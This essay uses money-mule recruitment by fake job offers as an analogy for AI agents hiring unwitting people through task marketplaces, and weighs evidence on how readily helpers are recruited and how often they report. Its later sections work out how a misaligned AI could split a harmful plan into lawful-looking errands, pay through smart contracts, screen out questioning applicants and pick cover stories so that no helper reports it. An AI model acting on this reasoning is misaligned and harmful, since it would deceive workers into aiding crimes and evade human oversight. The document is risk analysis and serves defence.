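# Money mule recruitment as an analogy for AI systems enlisting unwitting helpers

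## What money mules do and how fake jobs recruit them

A money mule is a person who moves the proceeds of crime for someone else, usually through their own bank account. Fraud networks recruit some mules by advertising what look like ordinary jobs, and many of the people who answer say they did not know they were part of a crime. AI systems can now hire strangers through job listings too. This raises the question of whether the record of mule recruitment predicts that an AI system with a harmful aim could get the help it needed from people who did not know what they were helping with.

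Muling is a form of money laundering. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, defines it as moving criminal proceeds through one's own financial accounts on behalf of criminals, sometimes for payment. The definition in *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), covers anyone who transfers funds at another person's direction. Read literally, that would include a company bookkeeper, but a mule moves money that comes from crime. According to the UK government's *Money mule and financial exploitation action plan* (2024), a mule may pass the money through one or more accounts, buy and sell cryptocurrency, withdraw cash and hand it over, or give criminals control of the account. The plan cites a National Crime Agency estimate that mules in the UK launder more than £10 billion a year. Recruiters,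 whom police call "herders", find mules and instruct them. The mules in a network need not know who the recruiters or the other mules are.

### Why a thief needs other people's accounts

A thief who has the password to a victim's bank account can usually order a transfer, but keeping the money is harder. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from the Federal Reserve's Regulation E, under which a US customer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer loses at most $50 and the bank covers the rest. If customers could easily send money out of an online account in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, a dishonest customer could move their savings to another account of their own, report a theft, and collect the same sum again from the bank. Banks could not afford to allow this, so Florêncio and Herley infer that they accept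 a password alone only for transfers they can reverse. For payments they cannot reverse, such as a Western Union transfer or a cashier's cheque, the customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign, which prevents them from disowning the payment later.

A thief abroad cannot impersonate the victim at a bank branch. The thief can open accounts under false names, but this is slow because US banks ask for government identification, a Social Security number and a personal visit. Banks also quickly freeze accounts that receive fraudulent transfers, so the thief would need a steady supply of new ones. It is easier to recruit someone who already has an account. This person, the mule, receives a payment that the bank can reverse and sends the money on by a method that the bank cannot reverse.

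In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief logs in to the victim's account and uses online bill payment to send $9,000 to the mule. The mule keeps a 10 per cent commission of $900 and wires the other $8,100 to the thief. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds the victim and reverses the payment, which takes $9,000 out of the mule's account, where only $900 of it is left.

| | Before discovery | After discovery |
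|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

On these figures the thief has robbed the mule, and Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, call mules the true victims of password theft, but that holds only for mules who can pay. They also note that the typical mule has a low income and little to take, and they guess that banks recover about 30 per cent of what such mules owe. If the guess is right, the bank bears most of the $8,100.

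Although the thief never keeps the victim's money, it makes the mule's task look like real work and gives the account the balance it needs for the mule's bank to pay out $8,100. The thief has to choose the amounts with some care, because a very large sum may tempt the mule to keep it, and a rapid series of transfers makes it obvious to the bank that money is only passing through.

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to the accounts of US consumers, and the details differ elsewhere. Action Fraud, formerly the UK's fraud-reporting centre, once gave a simpler reason for using mules: customers could not make cross-border transfers from UK online accounts, so a thief overseas needed somebody in Britain to receive the money and wire it on. Many frauds involve no stolen password. *Public service alert money mules*, from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer (FDIC OIG), explains that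 the victim believes a false story and sends the money willingly, and the criminals direct it to a mule's account to hide their identities. In all these cases, mules put distance between the crime and the payout. Organisers can lengthen the chain by adding more mules, for instance one who receives the transfer and another who turns the wired money into cash.

### From the advertisement to the frozen account

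Money mule recruiters use fake job offers, but they also work through friends, colleagues, romantic partners and social media. Fake job recruitment has followed a fairly stable pattern since the 2000s. *Understanding and Protecting Yourself Against Money Mule Schemes* (DeSantis, Dougherty and McDowell, 2011), written for the US government's computer-emergency team, describes the usual steps. Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed nine former mules, and two of them, identified as Linda and Josh, describe being recruited through fake jobs. All nine were unwitting, so their accounts show how a fake job appears to people it deceived, but not how often such offers deceive people.

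Recruitment begins with an advertisement or a message. The security company iDefense (2006) collected job titles such as Private Financial Receiver, Money Transfer Agent, Country Representative and Shipping Manager, and found recruiters using large career sites such as Monster.com. Military Consumer's *Scammers say help wanted*, a US government warning, lists payment-processing agents, mystery shoppers and interns. The job title may not mention money. Linda, who was on a zero-hours contract and applying for jobs on Indeed and LinkedIn, answered an offer of translation work, and Josh, who had been unemployed for a long time, found a post as a product distributor on a lesser-known job site. Recruiters also approach people directly, often by writing to people who have posted their CVs online and saying they would like to hire them. DeSantis and colleagues describe emails worded to get past spam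 filters. They also describe professional-looking websites, some in the name of a well-known company and some for a company that does not exist.

The applicant then has an interview or fills in a form, though recruiters vary widely in how thorough they are. One gang, described in KrebsOnSecurity's *To Catch a Mule* (2010), began with a long telephone interview about the applicant's work history, ethics and attitudes, then sent a questionnaire of about three dozen questions, including "How do you evaluate success?" A recruit called Mary told the blogger Uri that she had supplied references and then had to wait for a call from a psychologist in Copenhagen. The line was bad and the caller had a heavy accent, which Mary put down to the company being Danish. Linda had a phone interview. Josh had no interview and only had to send a copy of his passport, his address and his bank details. An interview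 also gives the recruiter the personal information needed for the next steps.

Successful applicants usually get a contract. Linda's arrived two to three days after her interview and offered £10 an hour as an independent contractor. She was to receive clients' payments in her own account, keep a 3 per cent commission and send the rest to her manager, who would supposedly handle tax and salary. She had never worked as a contractor, but she looked the arrangement up online and thought it seemed legitimate. Recruiters don't have to write these contracts themselves, because criminals have sold ready-made recruitment websites that include one. Help Net Security's *No money mule, no problem* reproduces a clause from one such contract, under which money that reaches the "representative" counts as the company's assets and the representative must forward it within 24 business hours. A mule who accepts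 that clause will presumably see keeping the money as stealing from an employer.

Some recruiters assign harmless work before the first transfer. The best evidence comes from the journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019), who for several years read the messages that a gang known as Evil Corp was sending to its mules. The gang ran dozens of fake company websites where mules logged in for instructions, and on all of them a logged-in user could read anyone's messages by changing a number in the browser's address bar. Krebs saw recruits doing menial tasks for days or weeks before they handled any money. He thinks the gang was weeding out unreliable people, since a mule who turned up late could cost it the whole sum. Linda did more substantial work, translating articles on finance research and IT websites through an online portal while payments of £50 to £60 came into her account.

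When stolen money was ready to move, Evil Corp sent its mules a friendly message. It told them that a client was sending them money that day and asked them to go to the bank immediately, withdraw it in cash, and wire it in equal parts, minus their commission, to three people in Eastern Europe. The "client" was in every case a small business whose payroll account the gang had broken into. The mules had to act quickly because the victim's bank would try to reverse any transfer they had not yet withdrawn. Banks often succeed at this. Florêncio and Herley report that thieves took $2 million from one US firm, Global Title Services, and $1.8 million came back. They also note that recruiters favour transfers just below $10,000, the level above which a US bank must file a report. Josh received money within 24 hours of applying, with instructions to send it abroad by Western Union. Linda was to forward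 hers each time the payments added up to £160 or £170.

DeSantis and colleagues say that criminals typically use a mule once and then recruit someone else, and Krebs, who has interviewed more than 150 mules, likewise found that most get a single transfer. But UK police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that recruiters push as much money as they can through a person until the authorities step in. Both probably happen, since some of the former mules in the study made one or a few transfers and never heard from the recruiter again, while others learned that something was wrong only when the bank froze or closed their account. Krebs reports that recruits went without the promised pay, or received a visit or a threatening letter from the police, about as often as they collected small commissions.

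A recruit can also quit. Josh grew suspicious when no products arrived for him to distribute and his contact dodged his questions. He still went to the post office and was filling in the transfer form when he asked his parents for advice. They told him to stop, and he left without sending the money. Linda realised what she was doing after six days, because she happened to fill in the researchers' survey about money muling. Both then received threats. Linda's bank also froze her account for a time, so she couldn't pay bills. A UK bank can also place a marker against a mule's name on a fraud database that hundreds of other firms consult. Which?'s *5 signs your loved one is a money mule* warns that the marker can stay there for six years, even if the recruiter tricked the mule.

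Most of this sequence copies real employment. Genuine employers also advertise on Indeed, search CVs, interview by phone, ask for references, issue contracts and request bank details to pay wages, and people who work from home for a foreign company may never meet a colleague. Commission and urgency also occur in honest jobs, but using an employee's personal account for the employer's money does not. *Money muling*, published by Report Fraud, the UK's current fraud reporting service, states that no legitimate company will ask for this. A recruit who knows that rule can recognise the fraud from the job description, before any money moves. Otherwise, the realistic details surrounding the odd request make it look like ordinary office procedure.

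### How much a mule knows

The FBI sorts money mules into three categories by how much they know. Unwitting mules are unaware of any larger criminal scheme and, according to IC3, generally believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules suspect a crime or ignore clear warning signs and carry on, for example by opening more accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules know the money is criminal and take part deliberately, and may advertise their services or recruit others.

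The Home Office also describes "unknowing" mules, whose accounts criminals obtain without their knowledge, for example by opening them with stolen identity documents. The FBI uses "unwitting" and "unknowing" as synonyms, so the two bodies' figures and warnings do not always cover the same people. The difference matters for any comparison with hiring, because an unwitting mule has agreed to do something and been deceived about what it is, while the owner of a hijacked account has not agreed to anything or been recruited.

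People can also move between grades. According to the FBI, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, and Jeffreson and colleagues caution that a mule may become more or less aware over time. Josh was unwitting when he applied, but he had serious doubts by the time he stood in the post office. If he had handed over the form anyway, he would have been close to the FBI's description of a witting mule. iDefense noticed in 2006 that some mules who suspected a crime persuaded themselves that the work was easy cash and that nobody would hold them responsible. The people who deal with mules also define the grades differently. UK support organisations would call someone unwitting if they did not know where the money came from, even if they profited, whereas police officers look at whether an adult genuinely understood what they were involved in. The label affects how police and banks treat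 someone, but Report Fraud warns that even a mule who did not know the money was stolen can face prosecution.

### AI agents and two kinds of ignorance

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as email, payments and websites. In a legal analysis, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of a trip from Paris to London, for which an agent can find the best train and also buy the ticket. An agent can hire people too, if its user supplies a payment card and a login. On a task marketplace, a website where strangers apply to do small paid jobs, it can post a job, write to the applicants and pay the one it picks. Some marketplaces have a programmatic channel, which lets software post jobs without a person at a browser. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines one such marketplace, RentAHuman, which opened in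 February 2026 specifically for AI agents. It had a reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but that figure counts sign-ups, not people who had done any work.

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people on the marketplace Fiverr to register the company and organise its meetings. The user never wanted a crime. By contrast, an agent that rents a getaway van because its user is planning a bank robbery is doing what its user, a criminal, intends. In both cases, the people who take the jobs may be equally unaware of the crime.

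Unwitting helpers may not know what the task is for or whether their employer is an AI, and they can know one without the other. One RentAHuman listing, which Krook quotes, came from an agent that wanted somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Whoever took that job knew that an AI was asking but had been given no reason for the errand. If an agent writing under its user's name hires a freelancer to proofread a restaurant menu, the freelancer knows what the work is for but not that an AI commissioned it.

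Mules don't know what the payments they handle are for. They are usually wrong about their employer too, believing they work for a translation agency or finance company that does not exist. That mistake matters because knowing the real employer would reveal the purpose of the payments. If Linda had learned that her manager belonged to a fraud gang, she would have known at once what the payments were. Learning that an employer is an AI would not reveal a job's purpose, because AI agents also hire people for harmless errands. A rule requiring every agent to identify itself would therefore not help a worker on RentAHuman learn what a job is for.

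Under English criminal law, too, a worker's guilt depends on what they know about the crime. Someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person is an "innocent agent". Krook's example is *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, who knew that he had given her the apple but not that it was poisoned. By the same reasoning, Krook argues, a worker's guilt depends on what they knew and intended, even when the instructions came from an AI that no court can try. Similarly, an unwitting helper is someone who does a task for an AI system without knowing the task's harmful purpose, whether or not they know that an AI gave it to them.

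## The view that an ordinary job offer is enough to get unwitting help

The idea that an AI system could get a stranger to work for it is older than AI agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, briefly described it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a very fast AI could be a great threat even if it could at first act only as fast as human hands, because it might need them just once, on the way to building faster tools of its own. In his example, the AI orders goods over the internet and then has to find someone to receive the parcels and follow instructions for handling them. This could be anyone online "who can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story".

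A fake job offer both pays and fools a person, so it fits this description well. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires only one such person, and the AI can presumably keep looking if the first few refuse. But he gives no evidence about how easy that person would be to find. He covers the helper in one sentence, and earlier in the chapter he warns that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often judge the opposite. He also expects an AI to try another route if one is blocked. Evidence that people would refuse this particular job would therefore not refute his wider argument, but that argument is no reason to think they would accept it.

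### Jobs that look lawful on their own

Krook argues that the worker might not notice anything wrong because an AI agent can divide a large goal into small tasks and give each one to a different person. In his starkest example, a user gets around an agent's safeguards and has it prepare a terrorist attack. The agent hires people to rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event is taking place, buy tickets to it and make a few ordinary purchases. Each errand is legal and looks innocuous, and someone given only one would not know about the attack.

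Mehta and Deshkumar make the same point in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. A request to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours looks harmless, whatever the employer wants the information for. They also outline a scheme in which one worker creates verified accounts and another poses as the person the accounts describe. Neither has to know the other exists.

A fraud gang can't divide its work this cleanly, because it eventually has to ask recruits to pass other people's money through their own accounts, as in Linda's contract. The person who rents storage space for Krook's imagined attack gets no such odd request. The best argument for the view from the mule record is that if people accept a job with a plain warning sign, they should accept a job without one at least as readily.

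Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios, which differ in what the user wanted:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it, as with the pyramid scheme.
- The user is anonymous, and nobody can establish whether they wanted the crime.
- A user instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and those agents hire people. Krook compares this to a terrorist organisation made up of separate cells, whose members know nothing of what the other cells are doing.

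He later adds the cases of a lone user who sets out to commit a crime and a group of users with no chain of command. Although these differences matter a great deal to a prosecutor, they hardly matter to the worker, who sees a job advertisement in every case.

### Why nobody may answer for the crime

A criminal conviction normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. Krook cites the English case *Johnson v Youden*, in which Lord Goddard held that a person who helps with an offence is guilty only if they know "the essential matters" that make it an offence. Someone who rents storage space without knowing about the attack does not meet that test, and neither does someone who honestly but wrongly believes that nothing illegal will happen.

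Under the "innocent agent" principle, the law holds the person who arranged the crime responsible, such as the husband in the poisoned-apple case, so there is usually somebody to punish. But if an AI agent arranged the crime, a court cannot convict it. The user may have asked only for something lawful, and the developer may not have foreseen what the agent would do. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict.

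To measure the gap, Krook assesses whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of his five scenarios, which makes 20 combinations. He finds clear liability in one, that of a user who meant to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine he finds none. These figures make the gap look worse than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable under current law in any scenario. The tally also doesn't measure how often each scenario would occur. Krook accepts that a court might find a user or developer negligent if they could have foreseen the crime.

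The gap matters less for recruitment than for deterrence. A person who thinks they are renting out storage space isn't weighing the risk of prison, so a legal protection they have never heard of won't make them more willing. The gap could make users and developers less careful about what their agents do, which would give a misaligned AI system more opportunity to hire people. It could also reassure a worker who has doubts, but Krook notes that a "don't ask questions" attitude may count as a guilty state of mind, which would weaken the protection. He also expects the law to demand more care from workers as the risks of AI agents become better known. His example of an order that a worker should investigate first is a request to accept a huge transfer of money, which is what recruiters ask of mules, so his argument is stronger for ordinary errands than for mule work.

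### Finding workers and paying them

According to Mehta and Deshkumar, security experts have generally assumed that criminals can find accomplices only on dark-web forums, through encrypted messages or in person. These methods are slow, which limits how many people a criminal can recruit. Mehta and Deshkumar list five ways RentAHuman, the marketplace for AI agents, differs from an underground forum. Mule recruiters do not fit the old assumption either, so it is useful to compare their methods with the list.

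| Change | On a marketplace for AI agents | Among mule recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated posting | Software can advertise and book workers | Mostly manual, with emails and phone interviews |
| Open-web access | Nobody needs to know how to use the dark web | The same: they advertise on ordinary job sites |
| Escrow | The marketplace holds the pay until the job is complete | None: mules depend on a commission that may never come |
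| Geographic reach | Jobs in 46 countries, 91.7 per cent of them open to remote workers | They hire from abroad, but need people with suitable bank accounts |
| Deniability | Workers see the task but not its purpose | The same for unwitting mules |

Mule recruiters were already using large career sites in 2006, so open-web access and deniability are new only in comparison with underground forums. This supports the view that an ordinary job offer is enough, because unwitting help depends most on these two features and both have a long record of use.

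Automated posting does change recruitment. The gang that recruited Mary needed somebody to conduct its long interviews and read the questionnaires. An AI agent could hold many such conversations at once, at little cost, and tailor each to the applicant. Losing a recruit would then matter less, although automation would not by itself make any one person more likely to accept.

The marketplace's geographic reach helps an agent less than the figures suggest. If 91.7 per cent of jobs are open to remote workers, most of them are work that people can do at a computer, but Yudkowsky's helper has to be where the parcels arrive. An agent that needs somebody at a particular address has far fewer people to choose from than one that needs somebody to make a phone call.

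Escrow deals with a worker's reasonable fear that a stranger won't pay, though Mehta and Deshkumar found that some requesters could get the work done before they owed anything. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, describe a stronger guarantee. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency payments. It can hold money and pay it out automatically when its conditions are met, and in most cases nobody can alter it once it is on the blockchain, not even its author. A supplier who delivers will get paid without having to trust the buyer or even know who the buyer is.

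Marino and Juels expect automatic payment to bring an AI agent two kinds of supplier. Some would be criminals, such as sellers of stolen passwords, who tend not to trust their customers and cannot sue them. Others would be honest businesses selling something like computing power, unaware that their customer is an AI, let alone a harmful one. Only the honest suppliers would be unwitting helpers, because someone who commits a crime for a reward knows it is a crime, even if they may not know that an AI offered the reward.

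Automatic payment probably matters more to criminals than to honest freelancers, who can already rely on a marketplace's escrow or take a client to court. Mule recruiters have also found plenty of people without guaranteeing them anything. Automatic payment works only if the contract can verify that the job is complete, which is likely to be harder for an errand across town than for a purchase of computing power. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that users can lose their anonymity when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and that the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds.

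Their paper does support a more basic part of the case, that an agent can have money to spend. They describe an agent, Terminal of Truths, that received a wallet containing a joke currency and promoted it until its value passed $1 million. They also point out that a smart contract can keep offering a reward after someone shuts down the agent that created it.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together, their claims give five premises:

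1. An AI system can divide a harmful plan so that the parts it needs people for look like lawful jobs. *This does not rest on the mule record.* It comes from Krook and from Mehta and Deshkumar.
2. An AI agent can advertise those jobs, choose among the applicants and pay them before anyone who would object finds out. *This does not rest on the mule record.* It depends on how marketplaces, payment systems and AI developers monitor agents.
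3. People will take an ordinary-looking job from an employer they have never met. *This rests on the mule record.*
4. Enough of them will finish the job before they realise what it is for. *This rests on the mule record*, and in particular on whether mules who say they did not know are telling the truth.
5. The plan can survive the people who refuse, quit or become suspicious. *This rests partly on the mule record*, which shows that gangs replace their recruits all the time.

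If all five hold, an AI system with a harmful aim can get the human help it needs by offering ordinary jobs.

The claim that a plan can survive its failed recruits is the hardest to apply to AI systems. A gang that loses one mule usually loses one payment and can still profit from the others. But if a plan consists of several different errands, all of them have to succeed. A worker who refuses only delays the AI, which can hire another, but a worker who alerts the police or the marketplace may end the whole plan.

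Splitting the work into smaller jobs makes each one look more innocent, but it also means hiring more people who might raise the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker has a 2 per cent chance of raising it, independently of the others. With five workers, the chance that nobody does is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. With fifty, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The view is therefore more convincing for plans that need a few people briefly, like Yudkowsky's, than for plans that need something like a large organisation.

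### What the view predicts

Yudkowsky's version of the claim, that somebody somewhere would do the job, is almost impossible to test because no number of refusals would disprove it, though one success would prove it. A more useful version is that an AI agent posting an ordinary-looking job can *usually* get it done, at modest cost, by someone who doesn't see the harm in it. This version yields predictions about money mules as well as AI agents.

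If this view is right, a large share of the people who become mules through fake jobs should be unaware of the crime when they make their first transfer. Their own word is not enough evidence of this, since a mule who faces prosecution or a closed bank account has a good reason to claim ignorance. If most of them suspected something and carried on for the money, AI systems might still find willing workers, but these would be witting helpers, whom the threat of punishment could deter.

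If this view is right, police and banks will also struggle to reduce recruitment for long. A warning about money mules does little for someone who thinks they have been hired as a translator, and when a bank closes one account, the recruiter can look for someone else. A lasting fall in recruitment after a warning campaign or a new bank check would count against the view, unless recruiters had moved to other banks or other kinds of victim.

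If this view is right, then where AI agents have posted jobs that served a harmful purpose, people will have applied, asked few questions and finished the work. Telling them that their employer was an AI will have made little difference. The view would be weaker if workers often refused, asked questions the agent could not answer plausibly, or reported the job to the marketplace.

An experiment could test Krook's argument about divided tasks more directly. Researchers could show some workers a single errand from a fictional harmful plan and others several errands from the same plan, then compare how many object. If dividing a plan hides it as well as Krook thinks, the workers who see one errand should object much less often. If both groups object equally often, dividing the work doesn't help an AI system hide its plan and only means it has to hire more people.

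## The view that recruited people are the weakest part of a scheme

One view is that recruits are a scheme's main weakness, because a scheme that depends on strangers can grow only as fast as it finds them, and any of them might expose it. Research on bank fraud suggests that recruits are scarce. Whether they also endanger the scheme depends on how often they report what they see and what happens when they do.

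### Why the supply of mules limits bank fraud

Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves have far more stolen passwords than they can use, because each theft also needs a mule. Once the bank reverses the payment and freezes the mule's account, the mule is in debt and the thief needs a new one for the next theft. Finding one takes persuasion, whereas malicious software can collect passwords by the thousand.

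Suppose a gang has 1,000 working passwords and 10 mules, and each mule moves one payment of $9,000 and keeps $900.

| Passwords | Mules | The gang receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $81,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | $81,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | $162,000 |

This gang could double its income by recruiting ten more mules, but it would make no more money from another thousand passwords. Florêncio and Herley compare the stolen passwords to a large lake that drains through "a narrow pipe of mules". If they are right, making passwords harder to steal might not reduce fraud until thieves had fewer passwords than their mules could use.

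They have some figures to support this. Researchers who watched Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days. At that rate, and with one transfer per mule, the criminals behind this network alone would have needed about 303,000 mules a year to use them all. A Cisco security report put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity as high as 10,000 to 1. Sellers on underground markets asked at most about 5 per cent of an account's balance for its password, and Florêncio and Herley reason that nobody who could empty the account would sell the password so cheaply.

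The prices are weaker evidence than they look. They are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of a completed sale. A low price also shows only that accounts are hard to empty, and the banks' fraud detection could be as much the reason as a shortage of mules. In five thefts they list, from US businesses and a charity, banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million taken, and more mules would not by themselves have prevented that. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley write only that mule recruitment "appears" to be the true bottleneck.

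Frauds in which the victim sends the money willingly, now a major concern in the UK, support this view on one point. The criminals don't need the victim's password, but they still need mules. *Following the Fraud*, from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that many of these payments still go into mules' accounts.

### Recruits who forward parcels

A recruit can be valuable to a gang and still be easy to replace. In *Drops for Stuff*, Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) studied mules who handle goods instead of money. A thief buys a phone or a camera with a stolen credit card and has the shop send it to a recruit's home. The recruit has answered an advertisement for part-time work and believes the employer is a shipping company. They repack the item, attach a prepaid label and post it abroad, usually to the Moscow area. The recruitment website's operators rent these recruits out to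 many thieves.

Working with the FBI and US postal investigators, Hao and colleagues obtained records from seven such websites, covering various periods between 2010 and 2015. The records included parcel logs, shipping labels, recruits' identity documents and private messages, though not all of these for every site. The busiest site handled 5,996 parcels in nine months and used 881 recruits, or nearly 100 a month. Each recruit forwarded about seven parcels on average, together worth about $5,600 at the site's average price.

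Hao and colleagues could follow individual recruits on one site, which promised them $2,500 a month. Most lasted about 30 days. One recruit asked on the second day when the first pay cheque would come, and asked again on days 30 and 35. The operator replied that the recruit had to send off all the remaining parcels first. The recruit asked once more on day 36 and got no answer. Hao and colleagues found similar complaints and no message showing that any recruit had been paid. They infer that operators deliberately drop people just before payday, which also lets them advertise high salaries they will never have to pay.

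These operators therefore planned on losing every recruit within weeks. They could keep new recruits in reserve, and they compensated their customers, the thieves, for some losses. If a recruit stole a parcel, the customer got free shipping on the next one or up to 15 per cent of the item's value. The operators paid nothing for parcels intercepted by the authorities, which they classed as an act of God.

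Yet thieves paid one operator as much as half of an item's value to use its recruits, which they would probably not have done if they could easily have found their own. The supply of recruits limited how much the thieves could earn, but they lost only a few parcels when they lost any one recruit.

Recruits did cause trouble when they became suspicious. Some operators' customers had bought the shipping labels with stolen cards, and post office clerks began asking recruits where the labels came from. Operators responded by banning such labels and threatening thieves with fines of up to $1,000. The clerks' questions raised the operators' costs and made them more careful, but didn't stop the business.

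### Each helper as a witness

An AI system that hires people leaves each of them with evidence, such as a job advertisement, messages and a record of payment. They can ask what the job is for. They can refuse, as in a case Krook cites where a software maintainer rejected an AI agent's code. They can also report the job to the police or the marketplace. If each of *k* helpers independently reports with probability *p*, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

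| Chance that each helper reports | 5 helpers | 20 helpers | 100 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1 per cent | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1 per cent | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If each helper has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the scheme, a plan with 100 helpers is almost certain to produce a report, but if the chance is 0.1 per cent, it will probably produce none. The argument therefore depends on the reporting rate, which nobody has measured for AI hiring.

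Florêncio and Herley use the same formula for a thief who tries to steal $10,000 in 1,000 small payments, hoping that the victims will overlook them. To have an even chance of escaping notice every time, the thief needs the risk of detection on each payment to be below 0.07 per cent. They conclude that large transfers are the better choice. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that divides one suspicious job into ten innocent-looking ones for ten people. Dividing the job lowers the overall risk of a report only if each new job is less than about a tenth as likely to lead to one as the original.

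In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a similar model to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He took his leak rates from scandals that had come to light. The lowest, about 4 in a million per person per year, comes from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, and the highest, about 2.5 in 10,000, from flawed forensic work at the FBI. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

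Both rates are far below the 5 per cent in the top row of the table, but they describe people inside an organisation, who have a career to lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. A freelancer who reports a strange job loses only a small fee, but usually gets no reward for reporting it.

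Grimes also counts only the people who know about the deception. A person who rents out storage space for an attack they have never heard of has no secret to leak, so 100 unwitting helpers are not equivalent to 100 conspirators. For them, *p* has to combine the chance that a helper notices something wrong, the chance that a helper who notices reports it, and the chance that somebody acts on the report in time. If half of helpers notice, a fifth of those report, and half of the reports lead to action, *p* is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. If only one report in ten leads to action, *p* falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that a plan with 20 helpers survives rises from 36 to 82 per cent.

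### Whether helpers act independently

The formula also assumes that the helpers' decisions are statistically independent. This is unlikely if they have all answered similar advertisements, because a good cover story will fool most of them and a bad one will alarm many.

Suppose that with half of all cover stories nobody reports the job, and with the other half each helper has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that none of 20 helpers reports is now 56 per cent instead of 36 per cent, and for 100 helpers it is 50 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Large plans are much more likely to go unreported than the simple formula implies, because a plan with a good cover story can add helpers at no extra risk. The AI system still has a 50 per cent chance of picking a bad cover story, and a plan with a bad one and 100 helpers is almost sure to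 fail.

A plan is riskier when its helpers talk to each other, because two people who have each done one errand may work out together what neither could see alone. The reshipping sites made this harder by letting recruits contact people only through the site's own message system. Workers on an open marketplace can talk elsewhere, and Krook mentions that some users have already called RentAHuman a scam.

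An AI system could also lower the risk by giving applicants a harmless task first and dropping anyone who asks awkward questions. The people who remained would be less likely to report it than the average applicant. Those it dropped would still have seen the advertisement but not the harmful task.

### Whether anyone acts on a report

Surveys of fraud victims give a rough idea of how often people report. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission and found that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45 per cent of cases. That figure includes complaints to the seller. Complaints of that kind would do little to expose an AI system's plan, because a worker who complained only to the employer would be complaining to the AI, much as the unpaid reshippers wrote to the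 operator who was cheating them.

In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, Raval compared complaints to the authorities with lists of actual victims in four law-enforcement cases and found several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. If workers reported odd jobs as rarely as that, *p* would be well under 1 per cent. They might report even less often than fraud victims, since they have been paid and have lost nothing. But someone who suspects they have helped to prepare an attack has a much stronger reason to call the police than someone who has bought a worthless product.

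A report also has to reach somebody with a reason to act on it. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, measured how long different kinds of illegal website stayed online. Sites that imitated a bank or other company to steal passwords lasted about four hours on average if that company knew about them. The 67 mule-recruitment sites in the study lasted 308 hours, or nearly 13 days. No bank tried to remove them, even though the mules were helping thieves rob bank customers. Moore and Clayton explain that a bank could not tell whether removing a site would help itself or its competitors. That left the job to volunteers, who gave it low priority because they thought the mules were complicit.

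One case suggests that recruitment sites disappear much sooner when someone has a motive to remove them. In October 2007 criminals used the name of a real firm, the Draper Investment Company, on seven recruitment sites. All seven disappeared at the same moment, apparently because the firm had taken action, and none had lasted more than 62 hours. Eight days later the same design reappeared under the name of an invented firm, so there was no real firm to complain. Those sites lasted 214 hours on average.

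Dividing a scheme into parts can also make reports less effective. The rock-phish gang registered meaningless web addresses and used hijacked computers to pass visitors on to a hidden server. The company that registered an address for the gang saw no bank's name in it, and the owner of a hijacked computer found no fake bank page on it. Moore and Clayton think this is why the company and the owner struggled to recognise the fraud. The gang's sites lasted 70 hours on average, even though they imitated several banks at once and so attracted more attention than most.

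Reports about an AI system's errands could fail in the same way. A police officer who hears that a stranger paid someone to rent storage space has no obvious crime to investigate, and workers hired through different marketplaces would report to different companies. A marketplace has some reason to protect its reputation, but it may lack the incentive a bank has when criminals copy its website. Helpers are therefore more likely to report a job than to stop the plan by reporting it.

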